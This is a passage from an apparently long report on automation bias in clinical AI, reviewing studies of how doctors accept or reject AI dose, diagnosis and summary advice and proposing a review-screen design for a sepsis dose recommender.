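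The AI's advice shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 mL an hour compared with no advice. Adding an explanation did not increase the shift, which was 85 mL. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted them by 70 mL, which was not statistically significant. The study measured influence rather than error, because nobody knew the best dose for these patients. However, doctors' attitudes to AI, measured beforehand, did not significantly predict how closely they followed its advice, which gives a reason to doubt that doctors simply ignore a tool they dislike.

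In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) used cases with known diagnoses so that they could measure accuracy. They randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The participants were not ICU specialists, but the patients in the cases had acute respiratory failure, a common reason for intensive care. For each patient, participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term lung damage, often from smoking) was a cause.

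Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. The results were:

| What the clinician saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

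The biased model without explanations therefore led to about one extra wrong judgement in every nine. Adding explanations recovered 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have made no difference.

The explanations marked the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used, and for the biased model those parts had nothing to do with the disease. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions, but "this was surprisingly not the case". Clinicians mostly erred by diagnosing a disease the patient didn't have. In the ICU, this error could lead to unnecessary antibiotics, or to fluid-removing drugs for a patient in shock who needs the fluid.

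### Faulty advice from language models

A language model's fluent mistakes might be harder to notice than an implausible number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

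Physicians who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group with faulty recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, so being free to ignore it did not protect them from its errors.

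These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If seeing faulty advice in other cases did no harm in those three, the adjusted loss on the faulty-advice cases was about twice the average loss, or 28 points. The training didn't prevent this harm but may have reduced it, which the trial couldn't test because it had no untrained group.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light colour showing how accurate the advice was likely to be. The score was based on ratings by three language models from different families. The physicians who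 saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The cues might help less with a model's natural mistakes. Researchers inserted the test errors by hand, so the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. But language models often make the same errors as each other, so in ordinary use all three might approve wrong advice that should get a red light.

Showing clinicians the model's reasoning may not help either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased answers removed much of that gain, and giving physicians the model's step-by-step reasoning didn't restore it.

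### Why the estimates differ so much

Concern about these errors is older than language models. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research from several fields and concluded that decision support usually improved performance overall, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced. It proposed counting how often a clinician abandons a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that this rate was between 6% and 11% in the healthcare studies Goddard and colleagues reviewed, and found a rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts.

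The 7% rate can't be compared directly with the 17% of unsafe doses missed, because the two figures measure different things. Suppose a doctor receives 100 wrong recommendations. She would have been right without help in 80 of these cases, but she abandons her correct answer in seven of them. Goddard's measure counts only those seven, but 27 of her final answers are wrong, including the 20 she would have got wrong without help. A hospital planning supervision needs to know the total, because the patient is harmed whether the tool misled the doctor or failed to correct her.

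How much wrong advice clinicians catch depends at least as much on the task as on the measure used. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

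General practitioners did even worse in a study cited by Nagendran and colleagues, where only 10% of 50 doctors disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. *Black Box Warning* describes another study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

Other clinicians have resisted poor advice quite well. *AI Support Shifts Antibiotic Switching Decisions* covers a UK experiment on when to switch patients from intravenous antibiotics to tablets, in which clinicians often disregarded incorrect recommendations. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 228 US critical care physicians. Those given simple recommendations chose the best treatment more often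 than they would have by always following the advice.

The most likely explanation for these differences is that clinicians can recognise some errors more easily than others without help. ICU physicians often choose noradrenaline doses, so an extreme one stands out, whereas a mammogram in the wrong category may look much like a correctly categorised one. This remains a guess, because no experiment has varied how recognisable the errors are while keeping the doctors and tools the same. If it is correct, 83% is a poor estimate of how many errors clinicians will catch in the ward-round summary, where a missing penicillin allergy leaves nothing on the page to recognise.

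### What makes clinicians miss more errors

In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI predictions. Half of the images had a time limit. Under the time limit, experts did not abandon correct estimates more often, but their errors were larger when they did, and they relied more on the AI overall. This partly supports the FDA's view that urgency makes automation bias worse. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research outside medicine is mixed, and that some studies found people rely less on automation when time is short.

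Clinicians are more likely to miss a tool's errors when they have competing tasks or the tool is usually reliable, and perhaps also when its output is reassuring. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. This is worrying for the sepsis alert because a nurse may assume that a patient is fine when no alert sounds.

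Findings conflict on whether experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, and experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But years of practice made little or no difference to how closely ICU doctors followed dose advice in the 2023 vignette study, and the seniors in the simulation did only slightly better than the juniors. Part of the conflict may come from mixing up clinical experience with familiarity with the technology, since a consultant who has used the same recommender for two years has plenty of both. Goddard's review, as described in PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, found evidence that experience and confidence in one's own decisions reduce reliance on technology, while familiarity with the technology can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts.

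The pathologists who had been more confident when working alone relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. A doctor who says she is sure of a dose after seeing the AI's recommendation may therefore be reporting her trust in the tool.

*Check the box!* describes flight simulations in which people showed less automation bias when they were made responsible for overall performance or accuracy. People who were told about the bias and encouraged to verify the system also did better than a control group. These results came from aviation, and the trained physicians in Pakistan still followed faulty advice, so a hospital should expect a warning to help somewhat at most.

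Explanations have often affected whether clinicians accept AI advice without helping them reject bad advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted recommendations more readily with a clinical explanation than with no explanation or a technical chart of the model's inputs. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the recommendations are right. Research reported by Digital Health Insights, in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged skin lesions, suggests that explanations can sometimes do more harm than good. Purchasers should ask vendors whether their explanations helped users reject more wrong advice, because evidence that users accept more advice or feel better informed doesn't show this.

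### Refusing good advice

The physicians at Imperial College also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. These were not necessarily all mistakes, because the physicians' own initial doses for the same patient varied widely, nobody knows the best dose in sepsis, and a safe recommendation can still be worse than the doctor's plan. The physicians were also asked about doses that a machine would give automatically, and some may have objected to the automation more than to the dose.

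There is stronger evidence that clinicians can fail to benefit from an adviser that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial, published in 2024, of 50 US physicians diagnosing written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76% and those without one scored 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The result doesn't show how often physicians rejected good advice, because some may have asked the model poor questions or not asked at all. Models have improved greatly since then, so clinicians could now lose more by ignoring them.

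In septic shock, rejecting correct advice can harm the patient as directly as accepting wrong advice. If the recommender correctly proposes noradrenaline and the doctor prefers to wait for another litre of fluid, the patient's organs get too little blood in the meantime. The hospital's records will show the delay as clinical judgement, so nobody is likely to investigate it.

### What the rates mean over 1,000 recommendations

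Suppose the recommender suggests 1,000 doses, of which 20 (2%) are unsafe. If doctors catch 83% of the unsafe doses, 20 × 0.17 = 3.4 get through. If they also refuse 29% of the 980 safe doses, they block 980 × 0.29 ≈ 284.

A unit receiving 120 recommendations a day would reach 1,000 in just over eight days, and an unsafe dose would get through about every two and a half days. Based on the simulation's confidence intervals, 1.8 to 5.0 unsafe doses would get through per 1,000 recommendations, and clinicians would refuse 206 to 363 safe doses.

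The other rows in the table use invented rates, apart from the 92%, to test how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Unsafe doses issued | Unsafe caught | Safe refused | Unsafe doses that get through | Safe doses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from the simulation | 20 | 83% | 29% | 3.4 | 284 |
| A senior stops every escalated unsafe dose | 20 | 92% | 29% | 1.6 | 284 |
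| Tired staff accept more of everything | 20 | 50% | 10% | 10 | 98 |
| Staff accept nearly everything | 20 | 20% | 5% | 16 | 49 |
| A better tool with the same vigilance | 2 | 83% | 29% | 0.3 | 289 |
| A better tool with less vigilance | 2 | 50% | 10% | 1 | 100 |

In the first row, doctors refuse about 301 recommendations, and only 17 of them are unsafe. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that staff are catching errors. Doctors also block about 17 safe doses for each unsafe one they stop. If every refusal of a safe dose did some harm, the refusals would do more good than harm only if the average unsafe dose were more than 17 times as harmful as the average refusal of a safe one. That seems likely for an extreme vasopressor dose. With the better tool and the same vigilance, the ratio rises to about 174, which makes the case for refusing so much advice far weaker.

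Even if nobody checked the better tool's doses, two unsafe ones would get through, fewer than the 3.4 that get past careful doctors using the worse tool. A hospital may therefore well prevent more harm by choosing a more accurate tool than by reminding doctors again to be careful. Checking is still worthwhile because the tool's error rate may change.

### From the simulation to a night shift

A junior doctor on a night shift may have five patients and 40 dose recommendations to consider over eight hours. If 2% are unsafe, she would see fewer than one unsafe dose per shift on average, whereas the physicians at Imperial College saw two across six patients. She may go several nights without seeing one, and by the time one appears, she may have come to trust the recommender and may be near the end of a busy shift.

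She may also see the recommendation before examining the patient. The physicians in the simulation always assessed the patient and chose a dose first, and nobody has measured how much of their 83% depended on doing so.

Escalation will probably also differ from the simulation, where physicians asked for help by answering yes to a question that a researcher asked each of them about every patient. At night, a doctor who wants help has to decide to wake the intensivist, perhaps for the third time. Juniors in the simulation depended on escalation more than seniors did, so if the doctor on duty hesitates to call, the unit loses a safeguard when its least experienced staff are working alone.

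A real unit also has safeguards that the simulation lacked. The nurse adjusting the noradrenaline can see the blood pressure rising too far, and a doctor who knows the patient may remember that fluid made her breathing worse yesterday. Nobody has established whether these safeguards outweigh the fatigue and interruptions.

Until a hospital has measured how often its own staff catch wrong advice, it could plan with a detection rate of 83% as the favourable case and 50% as a cautious one. The lower figure is a judgement, chosen because the radiologists did even worse. If ten unsafe doses in every 1,000 would be unacceptable, the hospital shouldn't rely on the doctor's review alone, and should limit the doses the recommender can propose or turn it off at night.

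## Designing the moment of review

A doctor's chance of catching a wrong dose depends partly on what the software shows her, when it shows it, and what she must do before acting on it. A hospital can ask the maker to change any of these. There is little evidence on how best to design them, and some of it contradicts what designers and regulators expected.

### One recommendation or several options

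Many designers assume that doctors tend to accept a single option but will think for themselves when they see several. In late 2025, Sivaraman and colleagues tested this assumption in an experiment on fluid and vasopressor decisions in sepsis with 228 US critical care physicians.

The model compares a patient with the 100 most similar cases in old records and groups those cases by which of twelve plans the patient received. Each plan combines one of four fluid choices (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic, which makes the kidneys remove water) with one of three vasopressor choices (none, one or several). The model recommends the plan with the smallest share of patients who died in hospital.

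The researchers first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients not used in its training. Their statistical method gave more weight to records in which doctors had done what the model would have recommended. Survival counted as +15 and death as −15, with small adjustments as organ function improved or worsened. Overall, the model's recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' actual decisions (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61).

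That advantage disappeared in complex cases. The model scored 1.43 points below the doctors when the plausible treatments differed widely, and 2.98 points below when patients had abnormal results in at least five of eight groups of measurements. Neither shortfall was statistically significant, but the drop from simpler cases was significant in both groups. Severity alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the model did about as well as usual in patients with high organ-failure scores. The overall figure would mislead a hospital that wanted help with its hardest decisions.

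For the experiment, the researchers wrote up six complex cases from real patients. One was a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia who was on a ventilator and noradrenaline. Her blood pressure had fallen to 80/45 and her heart rate was only 48. Each physician read four to six cases and chose a plan for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options. Five experienced intensivists had already rated every option without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that patient. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one of three formats for the AI's advice and withheld the advice in one of that physician's cases, chosen at random.

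| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did better than those who saw options to consider, but that difference could be due to chance. No format was significantly better than having no AI, though the single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077).

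The 31.8% figure implies that only about two of the six recommendations were optimal. Physicians clearly did better than they would have by always following the advice, but the fairer comparison is with the 47.1% they scored alone, since a doctor who ignored all the advice would presumably have scored about that.

### How physicians adapted poor advice

To find out how physicians responded to poor recommendations, Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the plans on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other. They called a plan "adjacent" if it matched the recommendation on one axis and was one step away on the other. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose adjacent plans 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without AI. When it was good, they chose adjacent plans 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% without AI. Physicians tended to accept the proposed fluid and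 adjust the vasopressor. In the cases with poor recommendations, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

The increase under poor advice was not significant on its own (p = 0.09), but the difference between the shifts under good and poor advice was significant. Physicians also chose the recommended plan more often with AI (26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without it), and this rise was not significantly smaller when the plan was poor. The same display therefore seems to have helped some physicians find a better plan and led others to accept a bad one.

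Sivaraman and colleagues think that unexpected advice prompted physicians to reconsider the patient. Seven physicians wrote that it had made them think harder or re-evaluate the case, and five of those seven had seen the single recommendation. Luck is another possible explanation. Only about four of the six recommendations were poor, and the large advantage of adjacent plans suggests that the best treatment was often one step away from the recommendation. Moving towards the recommendation, with or without careful thought, would then have brought some physicians to the right answer by luck. If the recommendation had been three steps from the best treatment, the same movement could have done harm. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so it needs repeating with more cases.

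The lists did not protect independent judgement as expected. When the options to consider were poor, physicians chose one of them 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% without AI. When the software wrongly advised against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. One physician wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and 23 said they would rather see what to do than what to avoid.

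Physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case. At that pace, a doctor with 40 recommendations in a shift would spend about 71 minutes reading and deciding, not counting time spent examining patients.

### The FDA's preference for lists

Under Criterion 3, the FDA accepts lists of options more readily than single recommendations. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, which covers the 2022 version, explains the agency's view that people may be more prone to automation bias when software offers one answer instead of a list. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the 2026 changes to this criterion substantive but "a bit confusing", and notes that both versions reject a specific output or directive.

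The sepsis experiment gives a reason to doubt that lists reduce over-reliance, but it is not conclusive. The difference in optimal choices between the list and the single recommendation was not significant. The lists contained two or three plans that sometimes conflicted, and a ranked list that explained when each plan applied might have worked better. The cases were all complex, and the experiment used a panel's opinion in place of patient outcomes.

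The physicians were also more experienced than a junior doctor on a night shift. All had at least three years' experience in intensive care, and 78% rated themselves experts in treating sepsis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Given a single recommendation that an expert would adapt, a beginner might order it unchanged.

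A large experiment in another specialty found some benefit from showing several options. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 physicians write treatment plans without help, with a search tool, or with software that set out several possible treatments and the conditions for choosing each. The plans scored 53.4, 61.1 and 66.3 out of 100 respectively. However, the score measured how many of the experts' requirements a plan covered, which software that lists conditions would naturally increase. It didn't measure whether physicians chose the right treatment. Physicians treating lung cancer have days to decide. Several of the researchers also work for the company that developed the software.

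The FDA considers whether a professional can judge the advice independently, while Sivaraman and colleagues measured the quality of the final choice. A format could leave more room for judgement and still lead to worse decisions. For the dose recommender, a list would probably not change the legal position, because the urgency of shock makes the tool a device in either format. The maker can therefore choose the format on clinical evidence.

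The FDA recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available. Sivaraman and colleagues similarly suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting the doctor open the alternatives. Nobody has yet compared this layered display with a plain recommendation in an ICU.

### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

With any format, the hospital can have the doctor decide on a dose before the software shows its own, which is called commit-first review. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports the best test of order so far, in which 70 doctors used a customised GPT-4 for diagnosis, not dosing. Doctors who saw the model's answer first did at least as well as those who saw it second. The second group improved from 75% on their own to 82% after consulting the model, so using the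 model mattered more than the order. The trial could reliably detect only a difference of about ten points between the two orders, so a smaller one may exist.

Doctors spent an average of 688 seconds on each case when they answered before the model and 631 seconds when the model answered first. This 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions. The doctors in the study were writing out diagnoses with supporting evidence, so a doctor who enters two infusion rates should need much less extra time.

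After doctors consulted the model for a second opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%.

Seeing the model's answer first probably worked well because the model was good. It averaged 87% on its own, so doctors who were influenced by its answer usually moved towards a better one than their own. In the complex sepsis cases, the model's recommendations were worse than the physicians' unaided choices, so the same influence would be more dangerous. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the advice, so their trial can't show which order helps doctors catch errors.

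Early advice has helped in another setting too. Cusacovich and colleagues showed family doctors suggestions while they were still questioning simulated patients. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without the suggestions. The study had no group that saw the suggestions later.

The case for having clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice comes mainly from experiments on automation bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier research, reports that withholding advice or requiring an initial judgement reduces this bias more reliably than explanations do. That evidence concerns single decisions. A doctor who has to enter her own dose 40 times a night may start copying the last hour's rates instead of reconsidering the dose.

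Commit-first review still seems the better choice for the dose recommender, because the doctor should already have examined the patient, the model may be least reliable in the hardest cases, and the physicians at Imperial College who stopped 83% of unsafe doses had all chosen a dose first. Choosing first also leaves a record of what the doctor would have done without the tool. But if a patient is deteriorating quickly, the doctor should be able to see the recommendation immediately.

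### When the software gives no recommendation

Developers can program a tool to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Engineers call this selective prediction and have often evaluated it by assuming that clinicians who get no answer decide as they would have without the tool.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. As in the group's earlier experiment with a biased model, the cases involved acute respiratory failure. Clinicians decided whether each patient needed antibiotics for pneumonia, a diuretic for heart failure, or steroids for chronic lung disease. They treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For half of the clinicians, the software hid its wrong predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". To imitate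 an imperfect filter, it also hid some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those hidden.

The table shows the results for the decisions on which the software was wrong or withheld its prediction.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

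Withholding predictions removed almost all of the overtreatment that the wrong predictions had caused but none of the undertreatment. Clinicians missed 42 of every 100 needed treatments when the software withheld a prediction, and 31 when they had no software. They had all ticked a box to confirm that a withheld prediction did not mean the disease was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have assumed it was absent anyway, or that the predictions still on the screen may have made other diseases easier to think of.

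Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience or training might therefore solve the problem, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly. Clinicians in the silent condition also rated the cases as slightly harder, which suggests that a missing answer may slow them down as well.

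A real tool would probably do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. No hospital has that information at the bedside, so a real tool would show some wrong doses, and a doctor who expects it to show nothing when it is unreliable might trust those doses more.

For the woman with septic shock, a clinician could mistake a blank space where a dose usually appears for advice to do nothing. The software should show why it has no recommendation and that she still needs a treatment decision. This wording makes sense given the experiment, but nobody has tested it.

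Another approach is to show advice only when the doctor asks for it. According to the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a meeting report, Pranav Rajpurkar's team gave AI assistance to 227 radiologists and found no average improvement in accuracy, although the model alone outperformed most of them. The assistance worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made performance worse. Rajpurkar therefore proposed showing assistance only to clinicians who are unsure. That would save time, but it would not help a doctor who is confidently wrong. In the sepsis experiment, physicians made suboptimal choices in more than half of the cases they decided alone, even though most considered themselves experts.

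### Explanations that make checking easier

Clinicians often ask for explanations, and 23 physicians in the sepsis experiment wanted to know the reasons behind the AI's advice. But explanations have a poor record of helping people reject wrong advice, including the doctors in the eye-tracking and biased-model experiments. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues set out both sides of the argument about explainable AI in intensive care in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024).

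The best argument for explanations is that they can expose a model that relies on the wrong information. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model of deaths in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that a patient would soon die. If visiting habits changed, its predictions could become wrong. Such explanations are most useful to the people who decide whether to buy the tool, because they have time to investigate it, while a doctor on a night shift can do little about a badly designed model except ignore it.

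The argument against explanations is that they can create unwarranted confidence and overload the reader. Many are also approximations that a second program produces after the model makes its prediction, so they may not reflect how the model works. Abgrall and colleagues add that a highlighted area on an X-ray shows which part of the image influenced the prediction, but not what the model detected there.

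*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. This is a useful standard for explanations on a review screen. A chart of how much each of 40 variables influenced a noradrenaline dose is harder to check than the dose itself, but a clinician can compare a line such as "based on a blood pressure of 80/45 at 03:40" with the monitor in a few seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

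The nurses and doctors whom Clark and colleagues interviewed in Bristol wanted layered explanations that took little mental effort and didn't require logging in to another computer system. They also look for changes over time, and one doctor said "it's all about the trend". A blood pressure of 80/45 means something different if it was 70/40 an hour ago. The top line of a layered explanation takes a few seconds to read, and the rest perhaps minutes. If the source data are wrong, the explanation will repeat the error.

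### Showing how certain the advice is

*SimClinician* (2025) cites research in which how often doctors rejected advice depended on whether the software presented it as a category or a probability, and whether the wording was assertive or cautious. It also reports that physicians under mental strain reject more advice, whereas pathologists who worked under a time limit relied on it more. A hospital therefore can't assume that pressure will make its staff more likely to reject advice, or less likely.

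A confidence figure can also mislead. In an invented example using the same method as the sepsis model, four of the 100 similar patients received plan A and none died, while 60 received plan B and 12 died. The estimated death rates are 0% and 20%, so the software recommends plan A. But with only four patients, the 95% confidence interval for plan A runs from 0% to 60%, while plan B's runs from about 11% to 32%, so the data barely distinguish the plans. Unless the maker sets a minimum number of patients per plan, software that picks the lowest of twelve estimates will tend to favour plans that few patients received. The screen should show how many patients each estimate is based on.

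Even a large number wouldn't show that the treatment caused the outcome. One sample screen from the sepsis experiment recommended stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors, and labelled this plan "low risk of mortality". Doctors usually wean patients who are recovering, and these patients are less likely to die whatever the treatment. Matching patients on recorded data may not fully remove this effect, because a doctor may have seen signs of recovery that nobody wrote down. A label such as "patients who had this plan died less often" would be longer but more accurate.

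Confidence displays take only seconds to read, and the traffic-light scores that Qazi and colleagues tested improved diagnosis. But confidence displays fail when the stated confidence doesn't match how often the tool is right, so a unit should leave out any confidence percentage that nobody has checked against its own patients.

### Steps that force a pause

Designers can also make the doctor stop and think before she accepts the AI's advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces this approach to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. It cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. The interventions that reduced over-reliance most were often those that users found frustrating or cumbersome, and too much disruption can add to mental load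 and lower performance.

Forcing people to pause doesn't always make them reconsider an AI recommendation. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant experiment on violence risk in psychiatry in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

The burden on the doctor depends mostly on how often the pause appears. A 45-second pause on each of 40 recommendations would take half an hour per shift, and the doctor would soon learn to click through it. If only eight recommendations triggered the pause, the total would be six minutes.

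The trigger for a review pause needs to be selective. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest marking complex cases, but in their records 40% of patients met one criterion, widely differing treatments, and 21% met another, many abnormal results. Pausing for every such patient would be too frequent in many units. A large difference between the doctor's dose and the software's may be a better trigger, because it identifies decisions where at least one of them is likely to be wrong. It will miss errors that the doctor and the software share.

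### A review screen for the dose recommender

At four in the morning, the woman with septic shock is receiving noradrenaline at 0.12 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Her mean arterial pressure is 61 mm Hg, below the target of 65. The junior doctor examines her, hears crackles in both lungs and opens the recommender. The sequence below is a proposal, and the patient data are invented. Each step draws on published findings, but nobody has tested the steps together.

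| Step | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Show the patient's data without a dose | The screen shows that her pressure has fallen for two hours. It marks her lactate result as three hours old. | The FDA recommends flagging missing or unexpected inputs. The clinicians interviewed by Clark and colleagues look for trends. |
| 2. Ask for the doctor's plan | She enters no more fluid and noradrenaline at 0.16. The software does not use her plan to calculate its own. | *AI Watchdog* reports less automation bias when people commit first. The model in the trial by Everett and colleagues often repeated doctors' answers. |
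| 3. Show one recommendation next to her plan | The software proposes 500 mL of fluid and noradrenaline at 0.12. She can open the alternatives with one tap. | A single recommendation had the best result in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, although it did not significantly beat unaided decisions. |
| 4. Give a short, checkable basis | The screen lists the readings behind the dose, says that 30 of 100 similar patients received this plan, and notes that the model has no data on lung sounds. | Explanations helped only when they made checking easier than solving the problem. |
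| 5. Pause if the plans differ widely | The 500 mL difference triggers one question: "What could make this recommendation wrong?" She enters "crackles in both lungs". | Considering why advice might be wrong reduced over-reliance, but frequent pauses frustrate users. |
| 6. Let her choose any dose | No option is already selected. She orders no fluid and noradrenaline at 0.16. | Physicians often improved poor advice by changing part of it. |

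If the software has no reliable answer at step 3, it instead displays "No dose recommended because the lactate result is too old. This patient still needs a treatment decision." The message is worded this way because Jabbour and colleagues found an increase in missed treatments.

The unit has to set the threshold for step 5. It could start with a difference of 250 mL of fluid or 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute of noradrenaline, which is 3.5 micrograms a minute for this patient. If the threshold triggers a pause for half of all recommendations, it is probably too low. The senior clinician's agreed range still applies, so a dose outside it requires a call even when the doctor and the software agree.

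If entering a plan takes 20 seconds and one recommendation in five triggers a 45-second pause, 40 recommendations add about 19 minutes to a shift, on top of the time needed to examine patients and consider the doses. The unit can reduce this by asking for fewer recommendations. If three of the doctor's five patients are stable and need one only every four hours, the number of recommendations falls to 22 and the added time to about 11 minutes.

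In an emergency, even 20 seconds may be too long. If the woman's blood pressure suddenly collapses, the nurse and doctor should treat her without opening the recommender, and the software should never block an order because someone has skipped a step.

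## Using language models for summaries, questions and diagnosis

A hospital can assess the risk of a dose recommender before anyone uses it, because the tool does only one job. Doctors can use the same language model to write a handover note and then a treatment plan, which carry different risks, so the unit has to match its supervision to each request as well as to the product.

The next morning, the woman with septic shock is still on the ventilator. Her team uses a hospital-approved language model to summarise the night, answer a guideline question and suggest a diagnosis. After the round, the junior doctor uses it again to draft a discharge letter for a man in the next bed. The table lists a proposed check for each use.

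| Use | What to check | Source | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary before the round | Missing events and allergies, and which drugs and fluids she actually received | Drug and fluid charts, laboratory results, the night nurse | Junior doctor. The intensivist reviews anything that informs treatment. |
| Guideline question during the round | Wording, edition, strength of the recommendation, and which patients it covers | The guideline itself | Junior doctor or pharmacist opens it. The intensivist decides whether it applies. |
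| Diagnostic suggestion | Findings that contradict it, and dangerous alternatives | The patient, through examination and new tests | Intensivist |
| Discharge letter | Medicines started, stopped or due to restart, allergies, awaited results, follow-up | Drug chart, laboratory system, the plan agreed on the round | The doctor who signs it. A pharmacist checks the medicines. |

### The summary of the night

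The junior doctor refused the 500 mL of fluid that the dose recommender proposed at four in the morning, but a summary could wrongly report that the woman received it. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (2026) found similar errors in summaries of calls about heart-attack patients. Several times, the model reported a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready. Two of the 31 summaries also put events in the wrong order. If the morning team believes the woman received the fluid and sees that her blood pressure stayed low, they may wrongly conclude that fluid doesn't help her.

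Omissions seem to be more common than false statements. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries produced inside their hospital's record system. They reported 46 omissions and five hallucinations (statements with no basis in the record), according to *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026). In one hallucination, a patient's narrowed heart valve was described as "severe" when it was recorded as "moderate". Most of the feedback was positive, but physicians could only report the errors they noticed.

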